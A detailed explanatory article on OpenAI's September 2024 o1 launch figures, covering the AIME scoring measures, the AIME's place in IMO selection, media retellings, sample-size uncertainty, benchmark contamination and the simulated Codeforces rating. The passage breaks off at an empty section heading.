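# OpenAI's o1 launch claims: 83% on the AIME and the 89th percentile on Codeforces

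## What OpenAI announced in September 2024

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced its large language model o1 on 12 September 2024 as the start of a new series of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Many people first heard of o1 through two reported results. It was said to have solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous best model, and to have reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Human Progress's *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, an extract from a news article in *Nature*, gives the exam result in almost exactly those words.

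OpenAI published both numbers itself, in two posts on the same day. In the product post, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024), which was addressed to customers, OpenAI wrote that "the reasoning model scored 83%" on "a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO)". That post links to the research post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which contains the technical account and full results. In its opening lines, OpenAI described the same exam more modestly as "a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad (AIME)".

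The exam is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). According to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), it lasts three hours and has 15 questions, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. Most students qualify by scoring near the top of an easier contest. AIME scores then help to select entrants for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants write proofs.

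The IMO is the international mathematics contest for school students, and each country can send a team of up to six. According to the IMO, contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and must give complete proofs. After the AIME, students must get through several rounds of selection to make the American team.

Codeforces runs online contests in which people write programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each member has a rating that changes with their results. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (2015), describes the rating system as a generalisation of Elo, which is used in chess, to contests with many participants.

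### What was new about o1

Researchers had known for some years that language models do better on certain problems if they write out their working first. Three weeks after the launch, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo gave a talk with the same title as OpenAI's research post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), and showed an example from 2021. A shop sold 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos, and the task was to find the total weight. The older model GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem, it calculated 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, then gave the correct total of 322.

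Written-out working of this kind is called a "chain of thought". Parascandolo said that the chains models produced when prompted were unreliable and could not go on for long, and that models had little text from which to learn to write better ones, because people rarely write down their inner monologue.

OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI applied it on a large scale to the model's chains of thought. Ahmed El-Kishky said in the same OpenAI talk that this produced longer and better reasoning than prompting could. The model would go back to correct mistakes, drop an approach that wasn't working, or split a hard problem into smaller ones. OpenAI's research post gives few other details about the algorithm.

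OpenAI's announcement includes two charts showing that o1's AIME score rises with more computation, either during reinforcement learning or when the trained model answers questions. OpenAI calls the latter thinking time. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy require multiplying the computation each time. Thinking time matters for the headline figures because OpenAI tested o1 at the maximum setting unless it noted otherwise.

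OpenAI chose the AIME because it could still be used to distinguish between the best models. Those models already did so well on the usual tests, two sets of math problems called MATH and GSM8K, that their scores no longer showed which model was better.

### The figures behind the headline

OpenAI put its detailed results in an appendix to the research post. The table below has the rows for the AIME and Codeforces, plus one other o1 result from the post's main text.

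| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024, re-ranking of 1,000 samples | not given | not given | 93% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile | 11 | 62 | 89 |

The measures are these (a "sample" is one attempt at a problem):

- pass@1 is the average share of problems that the model answers correctly with one attempt at each.
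- cons@64, short for consensus, is the share it answers correctly when it makes 64 attempts at each problem and hands in the most common answer.
- Re-ranking means that the model makes many attempts, here 1,000, and a learned scoring function chooses the one to hand in.
- The Codeforces rating is an Elo-like number, which OpenAI estimated by simulating contests against human competitors.
- The Codeforces percentile is the share of human competitors whom the model outperforms.

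The 83% and the 13% in the product post are both cons@64 figures, meaning that each model's answer was chosen by a vote over 64 attempts at the problem. OpenAI did not mention voting there, and a reader would naturally take "solved" to mean a single attempt at each problem, on which o1 scored 74%. The comparison was fair in one respect, since both models had 64 attempts. Voting made the contrast look slightly smaller, because o1 scored about six times as high as GPT-4o with voting and eight times as high on single attempts.

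OpenAI used more than one measure for o1's AIME score. *OpenAI o1-mini* (2024), a third post from the same day, introduced a smaller and cheaper model and gave o1's single-attempt score, 74.4%. In the October talk, El-Kishky returned to scores based on voting, again without mentioning the voting. He gave about 13% for GPT-4o, 56 or 57% for o1-preview and 83% for o1. Some outside accounts chose the single-attempt figure, including *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, which gives 74%.

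In the research post, OpenAI also claimed that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on the AIME. It tied that rank to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached only with re-ranking. But the rank may not depend on re-ranking. o1 averaged 11.1 on single attempts, and according to OpenAI's post on o1-mini, a score of about 11 was enough for approximately the top 500.

OpenAI reported inconsistent AIME scores for GPT-4o in its research post. In the main text, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, or 1.8 out of 15, and compared this with o1's single-attempt 74%. In the appendix, GPT-4o's single-attempt average is 9.3%, or 1.4 out of 15, and its score with voting is 13.4%, or 2.0 out of 15, so the 12% matches neither. The figures for o1 agree in both places. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy in the post, and there appears to be no explanation elsewhere.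 Different versions of GPT-4o or different run settings could easily account for it, but that is a guess.

Later OpenAI publications do not settle the matter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) repeated the 9.3% figure in February. In April, OpenAI reported 13.1% for GPT-4o in its GPT-4.1 results, but that score is for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it cannot be the source of the 13% in the September 2024 headline. The uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with o1, because on any of these figures GPT-4o solved only one or two problems in a paper of 15.

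### Which model scored 83%

The 83% on the AIME and the 89th percentile on Codeforces are o1's scores, and no customer could use o1 in September 2024. On launch day, paying ChatGPT users got o1-mini and o1-preview, an early version of o1. The preview scored 56.7% on the AIME with voting and 44.6% without it, and reached the 62nd percentile on Codeforces.

OpenAI did disclose this in the product post. Near the top, the company wrote that it was including evaluations for "the next update, currently in development", and the paragraph with the 83% opens with the results of "the next model update". But two sentences later the post refers to "the reasoning model", and after that to "their coding abilities", all under a title that announces o1-preview. The name "o1" was also ambiguous. The product post used it for the whole series, including the models released that day, while the research post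 used it only for the model OpenAI was holding back. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that the model in the ChatGPT menu had scored 83%.

ChatGPT subscribers could not practically have tried the voting method on o1-preview, because it took 64 attempts per problem. OpenAI limited them to 30 messages a week at launch and raised the limit to 50 five days later. At one attempt per message, a single AIME problem would have taken more than a week's allowance. Developers in the top tier of OpenAI's API could make 20 requests a minute, enough to run 64 attempts at all 15 problems of an AIME exam in about 48 minutes.

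The cheaper of the two available models, o1-mini, did better on both tests. By OpenAI's figures, it averaged 70.0% on the AIME with single attempts and had a Codeforces rating of 1,650, close behind o1 on both and far ahead of o1-preview. OpenAI had specialised it in science, mathematics and programming, which somewhat weakened its general knowledge. Customers could therefore come near o1's single-attempt results on launch day by using o1-mini, although the product post's title named o1-preview.

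OpenAI released the full o1 to ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers on 5 December 2024, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024). That month, in *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, OpenAI also began to report a stricter measure that gives a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four of its attempts. With voting, a model can get some attempts wrong and still receive credit, as long as the right answer is the most common one.

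It is unclear whether the o1 that OpenAI sold was the same model it had measured in September. OpenAI explained in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) that the version released to developers on 17 December had received further training. That version averaged 79.2% on the 2024 AIME with single attempts, about five points above the September figure. In the same table, o1-preview scored 42.0%, compared with 44.6% in September, so a difference of two or three points between OpenAI's own reports of a model with the same name is not unusual. In April 2025, OpenAI reported 74.3% for o1 at high reasoning effort, almost exactly the single-attempt result from the launch.

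## Whether the AIME is an IMO qualifying exam, and how the phrase spread

In the United States, the AIME is a qualifying exam for the IMO only in the sense that it is an early round contestants must get through. "Qualifying exam" can also mean an exam that earns contestants a place in the final, but no AIME score, not even a perfect 15, puts a student on the American team.

### From the AIME to the American team

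The route begins with two easier contests, the AMC 10 and the AMC 12 (American Mathematics Competitions). The MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 to take the AIME. The number of students who advance drops quickly after that.

| Stage | What students do | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 and AMC 12 | Multiple-choice questions | Part of the 300,000 who enter AMC contests each year |
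| AIME | 15 whole-number answers | 5,500 |
| USAMO and its junior version, the USAJMO | Six proofs | 250 in each |
| Mathematical Olympiad Program (MOP) | Three-week summer camp | 60 |
| Team selection tests | Proofs, spread over a school year | 24 to 30 |
| IMO team | Six proofs | 6 |

These figures come from different years. The 300,000, from the MAA's *Competition Updates*, includes a contest for younger children, so fewer students than that take the AMC 10 and 12. The AIME figure is an estimate. The MAA invited about 600 students to the two olympiads in 2026, roughly the top 11% of AIME participants according to its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined*, which implies about 5,500 participants. The olympiad and summer camp numbers come from *Contest Rules FAQs*, an unofficial guide by Evan Chen, a coach who has worked at the camp.

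Most of the selection happens after the USAMO. According to the Mathematical Olympiad Program's *Team selection*, students at the camp take a nine-problem exam over three days, and about 24 of them go on to the next stage (Chen, writing of an earlier period, gives 30). Those students take five more exams between December and the spring, the last of which is the following year's USAMO. The organisers add up the scores, out of a maximum of 126, and the MAA uses the totals to invite six students. Every problem counted requires a proof. AIME scores are only the last tie-break, for students who have identical results on every selection problem and are still tied after a comparison of their olympiad papers.

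The process is also slow. A student who first qualified for the USAMO through the February 2024 AIME, one of the exams OpenAI used to test o1, could not normally have joined the American team before the July 2025 IMO. The student would usually have had to take the AIME again before then, because students in the selection group are expected to qualify for their second USAMO in the ordinary way.

Contest organizers linked the AIME to the IMO before OpenAI did. The MAA described its 2024 exams as a series that would "culminate with the International Mathematical Olympiad", with the AIME as the first of the invitational rounds. USAMTS, a proof-based contest, offers students another way into the AIME. Its *Prizes* page is even closer to OpenAI's wording, calling the AIME "the second contest in the process of selecting the team". The MAA now writes, a little more carefully, that the series culminates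 in the selection process for the American team.

Even in the weaker sense, the phrase applies only to the United States. More than 600 students from 105 countries and territories took part in the 2020 IMO, according to the MAA's *USA Team Competitions*, and each country chooses its own team. Chen, who competed for Taiwan in 2014, describes a selection process there that consisted of three training camps with mock IMO papers and a final oral interview, and did not involve Taiwan's national olympiad.

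### The "top 500" and the USAMO cutoff

OpenAI based its "top 500" claim on o1's re-ranked score of 13.9, which it said was also above the USAMO cutoff.

The first claim holds up. If about 5,500 students take the AIME, the top 500 are the best 9%. An older score distribution gives a rough idea of where that group begins, though a full distribution for 2024 would settle it. In 2010, according to the MAA's *10 AIME Scores*, 3,618 students took the AIME I, the main sitting. Of these, 40 scored 13 or more and 171 scored 11 or more, and the best 9% began between 9 and 10 points. The average rose from 4.1 on that exam to 5.9 on the 2024 AIME I, so the top-500 threshold had probably risen by a point or two. That agrees with OpenAI's statement in its o1-mini post that about 11 points was enough. A student with 13.9 would have been far inside the top 500, and o1's single-attempt average of 11.1 was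 close to the threshold.

The USAMO claim is harder to check because the USAMO had no separate AIME cutoff in 2024. The MAA used an index equal to a student's AMC 12 score plus ten times their AIME score. It set a separate cutoff for each combination of papers, because the two versions of the AMC 12 (A and B) and of the AIME (I and II) can differ in difficulty. Areteem's *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs* lists the 2024 cutoffs, which appear in the first row below. The other rows give the AMC 12 score, out of 150, that a student would have needed with each of OpenAI's AIME results.

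| | AMC 12A, AIME I | AMC 12A, AIME II | AMC 12B, AIME I | AMC 12B, AIME II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index cutoff | 245 | 220 | 248 | 228 |
| With 13.9 (o1, re-ranking) | 106 | 81 | 109 | 89 |
| With 12.5 (o1, voting) | 120 | 95 | 123 | 103 |
| With 11.1 (o1, single attempts) | 134 | 109 | 137 | 117 |
| With 6.7 (o1-preview, single attempts) | 178 | 153 | 181 | 161 |

OpenAI's post gave no AMC 12 score for o1, so its claim does not strictly follow from the evidence there, but it is very likely true. The MAA describes AIME questions as much more difficult than those on the AMC 12, and a model that gets 13.9 out of 15 on the harder exam should manage 109 out of 150 on the easier one. The same is true, with slightly less certainty, of the 12.5 behind the headline 83%. With 11.1 and the AIME I cutoff, o1 would have needed to get no more than two of the 25 AMC 12 questions wrong.

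However, o1-preview, the model customers could use, would have missed the USAMO on its single-attempt AIME average whatever it scored on the AMC 12, because even the lowest AMC 12 score it would have needed, 153, is above that test's maximum.

The MAA has since given the AIME more weight. It doubled the AIME multiplier to 20 for the 2025–26 school year, and from 2026–27 a student's AMC score will no longer count once the student has qualified for the AIME. It will then make sense to describe an AIME score as above the USAMO cutoff.

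### From answers to proofs

The AIME and the IMO differ in kind as well as difficulty, which makes the distinction between them matter more. An AIME answer is a number, and the marker checks only whether it is correct. A contestant gets full credit for a correct number even if it came from a guess, a pattern in a few small cases, or a search through every possibility.

Graders at the USAMO and the IMO mark the argument. Each problem is worth seven points, and Chen explains that graders first decide whether a USAMO solution has all the main ideas. If it does, it starts from seven and loses a point or two for small gaps. If it lacks a main idea, it starts from zero and rarely gets more than two, even for a lot of progress. A contestant's total is therefore close to seven times the number of problems solved completely. A model that was good at finding answers but poor at justifying them could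 do very well on the AIME and get almost no points at the USAMO or the IMO.

IMO problems also take much longer. Contestants have an average of 12 minutes per question on the AIME and 90 on the IMO. In a July 2025 announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that top human contestants need about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and about 100 for an IMO problem. He added that IMO proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify. This makes training harder as well as marking, because reinforcement learning depends on telling good attempts from bad ones.

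Results from 2025 show how much a model's performance on the AIME and the IMO can differ. MathArena, a project that tests language models on newly released competition problems, found that OpenAI's o3, a stronger successor to o1, scored 89.2% on the 2025 AIME but only 7 points out of 42 on the 2025 IMO. Seven points is equivalent to one complete solution and is well short of a bronze medal. This is indirect evidence about o1, but o1 had a lower AIME score than o3 and is unlikely to have been much better at proofs.

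A test in launch week gave a small sign of the same weakness. OpenAI had illustrated o1's mathematics with a problem from the Putnam, an American university contest. George Tsoukalas, who works on a collection of Putnam problems written for the proof-checking language Lean, gave o1-preview the Lean version of that problem. The model did not produce a proof and left placeholders where the argument became intricate. The test was hard because it also required correct Lean, which even someone who knows how to prove the result may fail to write. The model kept mixing up two versions of the language.

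Newer models soon reached the IMO standard. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, scoring 35 out of 42 points (The Decoder, 2025). According to Wei, the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model that month. Both scores were exactly at the gold-medal threshold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The OpenAI team had only three people and had begun a few months earlier, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*.

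The grading of OpenAI's proofs caused a dispute that could not arise over an AIME score. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that the proofs had not been graded under the IMO's official guidelines (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*). Wei replied that three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently and had all agreed on the scores.

### Was the wording misleading?

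The main objection to "a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad" is that it names the famous contest but not the AIME, which o1 was tested on. Readers who had followed AI and mathematics in 2024 had particular reason to be confused, because in July Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal result on that year's IMO problems. Its system, which combined a language model with search, scored 28 points out of 42, or 67%. Readers who compared this with OpenAI's 83% two months later could have concluded that o1 was better at mathematics, although OpenAI's launch results for o1 included no proof-based contest.

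The phrase in OpenAI's product post was defensible, because the post was for customers, few of whom would have heard of the AIME, and the organisers themselves describe the exam as a step towards the IMO. But it was poorly chosen, because OpenAI's research post, published the same day, used "a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad", which is just as short and does not have the same problem.

Specialists seem to have been more interested in what o1 could do than in how OpenAI had described the exam. On launch day, Van Doorn (2024) started a thread on a forum for Lean users, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, to discuss the research post. One participant, Jason Rute, soon asked, "How is it at proofs?" About a week later, another guessed that OpenAI had checked only final answers. That must be right for the AIME, since there is nothing else to check. Nobody in the thread complained about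 the IMO reference.

OpenAI edited the product post on 17 September 2024 to announce higher message limits. It left the sentence about the IMO as it was.

### How the figures travelled

Journalists mostly took the sentence from the product post, which was the easier of the two posts to quote. The day after the launch, Das (2024), in *OpenAI unveils new model called OpenAI o1 aka Strawberry*, wrote on the Indian news site Firstpost that o1 had scored 83% "during a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad", against 13% for GPT-4o. Apart from omitting the exam's name, this accurately repeats what OpenAI had written. Other launch coverage dropped the word "qualifying" and so falsely implied that o1 had solved 83% of a set of difficult questions from the IMO itself.

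*Nature* repeated OpenAI's comparison in a news report in early October. The passage, which Human Progress reprinted, correctly attributes the score to o1 but omits the AIME and the voting. By then, the research post, which named the exam in its first sentence, had been public for almost three weeks. Publication in a leading scientific journal probably gave the phrase more authority than a company's product announcement could.

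By the following summer, the missing name had led to a clear mistake. In her July 2025 TechRepublic article on OpenAI's IMO result, Jackson wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had scored 86.7% and 88.9% on the AIME. "In contrast", she continued, o1 had scored 83% "in just a qualifying exam" for the Olympiad. That qualifying exam was also the AIME. A reader would think that models had moved on to a harder test within a year, when they had improved by a few points on a later edition of the same one.

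Some summaries also introduce o1-preview and then give the 83% and the 89th percentile as if both were its scores. Some wrongly explain GPT-4o's 13% as 1.8 problems out of 15, which combines figures from two OpenAI posts. The research post gives 12%, or 1.8 problems, while the product post gives 13%.

The most careful of these retellings is *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, which draws on the research post. It calls the exam "the 2024 USA Math Olympiad qualifier" and gives the single-attempt score of 74%. For Codeforces, it reports the 89th percentile and adds that o1 could submit up to ten solutions to each problem, a condition OpenAI left out of the product post. It also notes that the model with these scores "remains unavailable" and lists o1-preview's 62nd percentile separately.

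## What "solved 83%" means: voting, sample size and contamination

OpenAI reported scores of 74%, 83% and 93% for o1 on the same AIME problems. The scores differ because OpenAI used three ways of turning the model's many attempts at each problem into a result.

### From many attempts to one answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 accounts for this by taking the share of correct attempts on each problem and averaging those shares over the exam. A model that solves a problem half the time gets half a mark for it. OpenAI must have averaged several runs to get o1's 74.4%, because a single run through 30 problems can only give a multiple of 3.3%.

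The 83% comes from cons@64, a majority vote, which works like this:

1. The model attempts a problem 64 times, starting afresh each time.
2. A program reads the final number from each attempt and counts how often each number appears.
3. The most common number becomes the model's answer, even if it appeared in fewer than half of the attempts.
4. The tester compares that one answer with the official one.

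An invented exam with three problems shows how far the two measures can differ.

| Problem | Attempts with the right answer | Attempts with a wrong answer | Credit under pass@1 | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | Right |
| B | 40% | 60%, scattered over many numbers | 0.4 | Right |
| C | 30% | 50% on one number, 20% scattered | 0.3 | Wrong |
| Score | | | 53% | 67% |

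On problem B, most of the model's answers are wrong, but the wrong answers rarely match, so the correct one gets the most votes. On problem C, the model keeps making the same mistake, so the vote almost always picks that wrong answer, and the model loses the partial credit it had under pass@1.

In OpenAI's results, voting added 12 points to o1-preview's score, 9 to o1's and only 4 to GPT-4o's. As in the example, voting helps most on problems that a model solves often but unreliably, and GPT-4o probably had few of those. Voting also suits the AIME because its answers are whole numbers, which a program can easily match. Correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word, so a program could not count votes for them this way.

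Cons@64 takes a vote among 64 attempts, without using the answer key, and scores only the winning answer. It is easy to confuse with the measure usually called pass@64, which is much more generous because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 attempts is right. In the example, pass@64 would give the model full marks, since an answer that turns up in 30% of attempts is almost certain to appear at least once in 64, but someone would need the answer key to pick it out. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* reports a real case of this difference, in which GPT-5 solved every problem in a group of hard ones at least once in four attempts, but its average was well short of 100%. OpenAI's Codeforces test may have added to the confusion, because it counted a problem as solved if any one of up to ten submissions passed.

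Re-ranking, which produced the 93%, replaces the vote with a learned scoring function that picks one answer from the 1,000 attempts. This could get problem C right, because a good scoring function can pick a sound solution that appears in only a minority of attempts. It could also get problem A wrong if a mistaken solution scored highest because it looked convincing.

OpenAI has said little about the scoring function it used on the AIME. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives more detail about a related OpenAI system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. That system grouped programs that gave the same outputs, then ranked the groups using a learned score and the programs' results on test cases. It scored 213 points, while submissions chosen at random from the same pool averaged 156. AIME problems have no test cases, so the scoring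 function there had less information to use.

### Whether 74% would have been fairer

One view is that OpenAI should have led with 74%, o1's score on a typical attempt, because a student sits the AIME once and a ChatGPT user normally asks a question once.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it published the 74% in the same sentence of the research post as the 83%, and that it gave GPT-4o the same 64 attempts.

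Voting also has an advantage as a measure, because it filters out lucky answers. *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a blog post on a later exam, reports that o1 once got the right answer to a hard geometry problem by completely wrong reasoning. With four attempts per problem, pass@1 gives a quarter of a mark for such an answer. In a vote of 64 samples, it counts only if it comes up more often than any other answer.

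These replies show that OpenAI did not rig the comparison. But the product post leaves out the voting, so 74% is the better number for someone who read only that post and wanted to know how often the model would be right.

### What 30 problems can show

OpenAI tested o1 on both 2024 AIME exams, which have 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. It reported that o1 scored 12.5 out of 15 with voting, equivalent to 25 of the 30 problems. GPT-4o's 13.4% is equivalent to about 4 problems. Four out of 30 is 13.3%, so OpenAI may have averaged more than one vote.

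One way to express the uncertainty is to treat the 30 problems as a random sample of all the problems an AIME might contain. The Wilson interval then gives a plausible range for the model's success rate on such problems. If p is the share solved, n is the number of problems and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

o1 solved 25 of 30 problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 93%. GPT-4o solved 4 of 30, for an interval of roughly 5% to 30%. The gap between the two models is real, but 30 problems are too few to distinguish a true rate of 83% from one of 75% or 90%.

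The difference between o1 and o1-preview is less certain. The preview's 56.7% means it solved 17 problems, and its interval of 39% to 73% overlaps with o1's. Both models were tested on the same exams, so comparing them problem by problem would be more sensitive, but OpenAI's post does not include results for individual problems.

A model's score also varies by chance from one attempt to the next. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes five runs of o1 on the 2024 AIME, as a comparison for a new Microsoft model. The average was 74.6%, almost exactly OpenAI's single-attempt figure, although these runs took place months after the launch. The standard deviation between runs was 6.5 points, or about two problems. The report warns that even averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points for the same model. A vote over 64 attempts removes much of this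 variation, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few problems.

### Three kinds of contamination

A high score also means less if the test has influenced the model. This is called contamination, and it can happen in three ways:

- **Leaked problems:** the training data include the exam's problems or answers.
- **Similar problems:** the exam is new, but close relatives of its problems were already online.
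- **Steering:** developers do not train on the exam but use scores on it to make decisions, such as which version of a model to keep.

The 2024 AIME had been public for about seven months when OpenAI announced o1, so an obvious worry was that the model had trained on its problems. The best evidence against this is in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, where OpenAI wrote that its Codeforces tests used contests from December 2023 onwards, all held after the cutoff for both pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and reinforcement learning data. If that is correct, the February 2024 AIME also came after the cutoff.

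That is an inference, since OpenAI does not mention the AIME there or give a date for the cutoff. It also assumes that the paper and the launch table describe the same model, which is likely because both give o1 a Codeforces rating of 1,673. The inference may not hold for the o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024 after further training.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a leak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained a small open model on test questions with worked answers. Its average score on six tests was almost nine points higher than a cleanly trained model's. At first, given one question the model had seen and one it had not, one detection method ranked them correctly 89% of the time. After the model went through reinforcement learning on other questions, detection became harder, but about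 five points of the inflated score remained. Since o1 also went through extensive reinforcement learning, a clean result from such a method would be weak evidence against a leak.

Developers can steer a model toward a test even when they keep the test out of the training data. Abdin and colleagues filtered AIME 2024 problems out of their training data, but then chose the final version of one model because it had the best AIME 2024 score. That model scored 81.3% on the 2024 exam and 78.0% on the 2025 one, so any benefit from this choice was probably small.

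The evidence of steering is weaker for o1. A chart in OpenAI's research post plots AIME accuracy against training compute, so OpenAI measured the score at several stages. The chart does not show that OpenAI used those scores to select a version or change its methods.

### Altered problems

If a model has memorised problems, it should do worse when someone rewrites them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ThinkBench* on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 500 from 1983 to 2023. They made four altered versions of each problem without changing the answer. One version moved the problem to a new setting. For example, an equation about two real numbers became one about the growth rates of two plant species. The other three added typing errors or irrelevant text. A model's score on the altered problems was the average of its result on the new setting and its worst result on the other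 three.

On the 2024 problems, o1-preview fell from 50.0% to 48.4%, or about half a problem, and GPT-4o fell from 13.3% to 10.0%. On the older problems, o1-preview fell further, from 74.2% to 65.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the older problems had leaked into models' training data. They also point out that human contestants' median score in 2024 was much the same as in earlier years, about 5 out of 15, so difficulty doesn't easily explain why o1-preview scored 74% on the original older problems but only 50% on the original 2024 ones. The 2024 problems seem to have been less contaminated, which is reassuring about OpenAI's choice of exam.

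The test ran each model only once, and counting the worst of three results lowers the score of any inconsistent model, even one that has memorised nothing. An altered problem also needs the same method as the original, so a model that remembered the solution could still use that method.

### New exams

A better check is an exam written after the developers finished the model. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models within hours or days of a contest. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average over those attempts, without voting.

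Balunovic and colleagues also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Because one year's exam may be harder than the other's, they used human results to predict each model's 2024 score, assuming it would match about the same rank of contestant as in 2025. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. They concluded that AIME 2024 was contaminated for many models. In its *AIME Benchmark*, the testing company Vals AI also found the difference between the years suspicious.

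There is little sign of such a gap for o1. It scored 81.7% (±6.9 points, 95% margin) on the 2025 AIME, while GPT-4o scored 11.7% (±5.7). The 81.7% is a single-attempt score, so it should be compared with OpenAI's single-attempt scores on the 2024 AIME, not with the headline 83%. Those were 74.4% at launch and 79.2% for the version released to developers in December. Balunovic and colleagues tested the December version at medium reasoning effort, so they did not check the September model directly.

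Abdin and colleagues got a lower score for o1 on the 2025 exam, 71.4% over 50 runs. Chance may explain part of the ten-point difference, and different prompts or settings may explain the rest. Their score for o1 on the 2024 exam was only three points higher, at 74.6%. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that o1 scored 7% lower on the 2025 exam than on all the exams from 1983 to 2024, the smallest drop among five reasoning models. The score of Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 40% to 1%.

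Even a large drop would not prove contamination, because some exams are harder for models. Abdin and colleagues found that most models also did unusually badly on the 1994 AIME, which is too old for novelty to be the reason.

Balunovic and colleagues also found similar versions of eight of the 2025 exam's 30 problems online, on sites such as Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange. Most of the eight were easy, and the researchers judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results. A worst-case calculation supports that judgment. o1's score of 81.7% means 98 correct answers in 120 attempts. Even if it got all 32 attempts at those eight problems right, it still solved 66 of the other 88, or 75%. The stated margin of 6.9 points is probably too narrow, though, because it treats the four attempts at each problem as independent. With only 30 different problems, the uncertainty about o1's score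 on another AIME could be twice as large.

In February 2025, o1 scored 48.3% on HMMT, a harder student contest run by Harvard and MIT, and GPT-4o scored 5.8%. The top 1% of human contestants averaged 66.8% on HMMT and 84.4% on the AIME, so o1 was close to them on the AIME but well behind on HMMT.

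## What the 89th percentile on Codeforces measures

The 89th percentile is an estimate of where o1 would stand among people who regularly enter Codeforces contests. OpenAI simulated contests to produce the estimate, so its accuracy depends on how closely the simulations matched real contest conditions.

### How the rating works

In a Codeforces contest, everyone gets the same problems and usually has two or three hours to solve them. Contestants submit programs, which the site runs on hidden test cases with limits on time and memory. A correct program earns more points the sooner it is submitted, and contestants lose points for failed attempts. During the contest, they see only their results on a subset of the tests, called pre-tests. The site runs the full set afterwards, when contestants can no longer fix their programs.

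Ratings depend on where people finish. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the estimated chance that A finishes above B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

o1 has a rating of 1,673 and o1-preview has 1,258. The exponent is −415/400, or about −1.04, and 10 to that power is about 0.09, so the chance that o1 finishes higher is 1/1.09, or 92%. Adding up such chances over the whole field gives a contestant's expected rank, and a contestant who finishes above that rank gains rating.

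In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI printed this formula without the "1 +". That version gives o1 a probability of 10.9 against o1-preview, which is impossible. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because OpenAI also reports that its method recovered the known ratings of human competitors, which the printed formula could not have done.

A rating of 1,673 carries the title of Expert, which covers 1,600 to 1,899. Problems have ratings too, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem at their own rating. Someone at 1,673 would solve a problem rated 2,073 about 9% of the time, and the hardest problems are rated 3,500.

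### How OpenAI simulated the contests

OpenAI's procedure had four main steps:

1. It took Division 1 contests, the site's hardest category, from December 2023 and 2024.
2. The model could submit up to ten programs for each problem. OpenAI ran them on the full tests and counted the problem as solved if any one passed.
3. OpenAI turned the solved problems into a contest score and found where that score would have ranked among the human contestants.
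4. It then looked for the rating that made the model's ranks most likely, given the ratings of the people it was competing against.

OpenAI documented some of the details only for o3. It lists twelve contests for that model and each of their problems. To account for speed, it gave o3 the median score, on each problem it solved, of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI describes o1's contests in similar terms but doesn't say how it scored o1's speed. It gives no margin of error for either model.

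### Where the simulation helped or hurt o1

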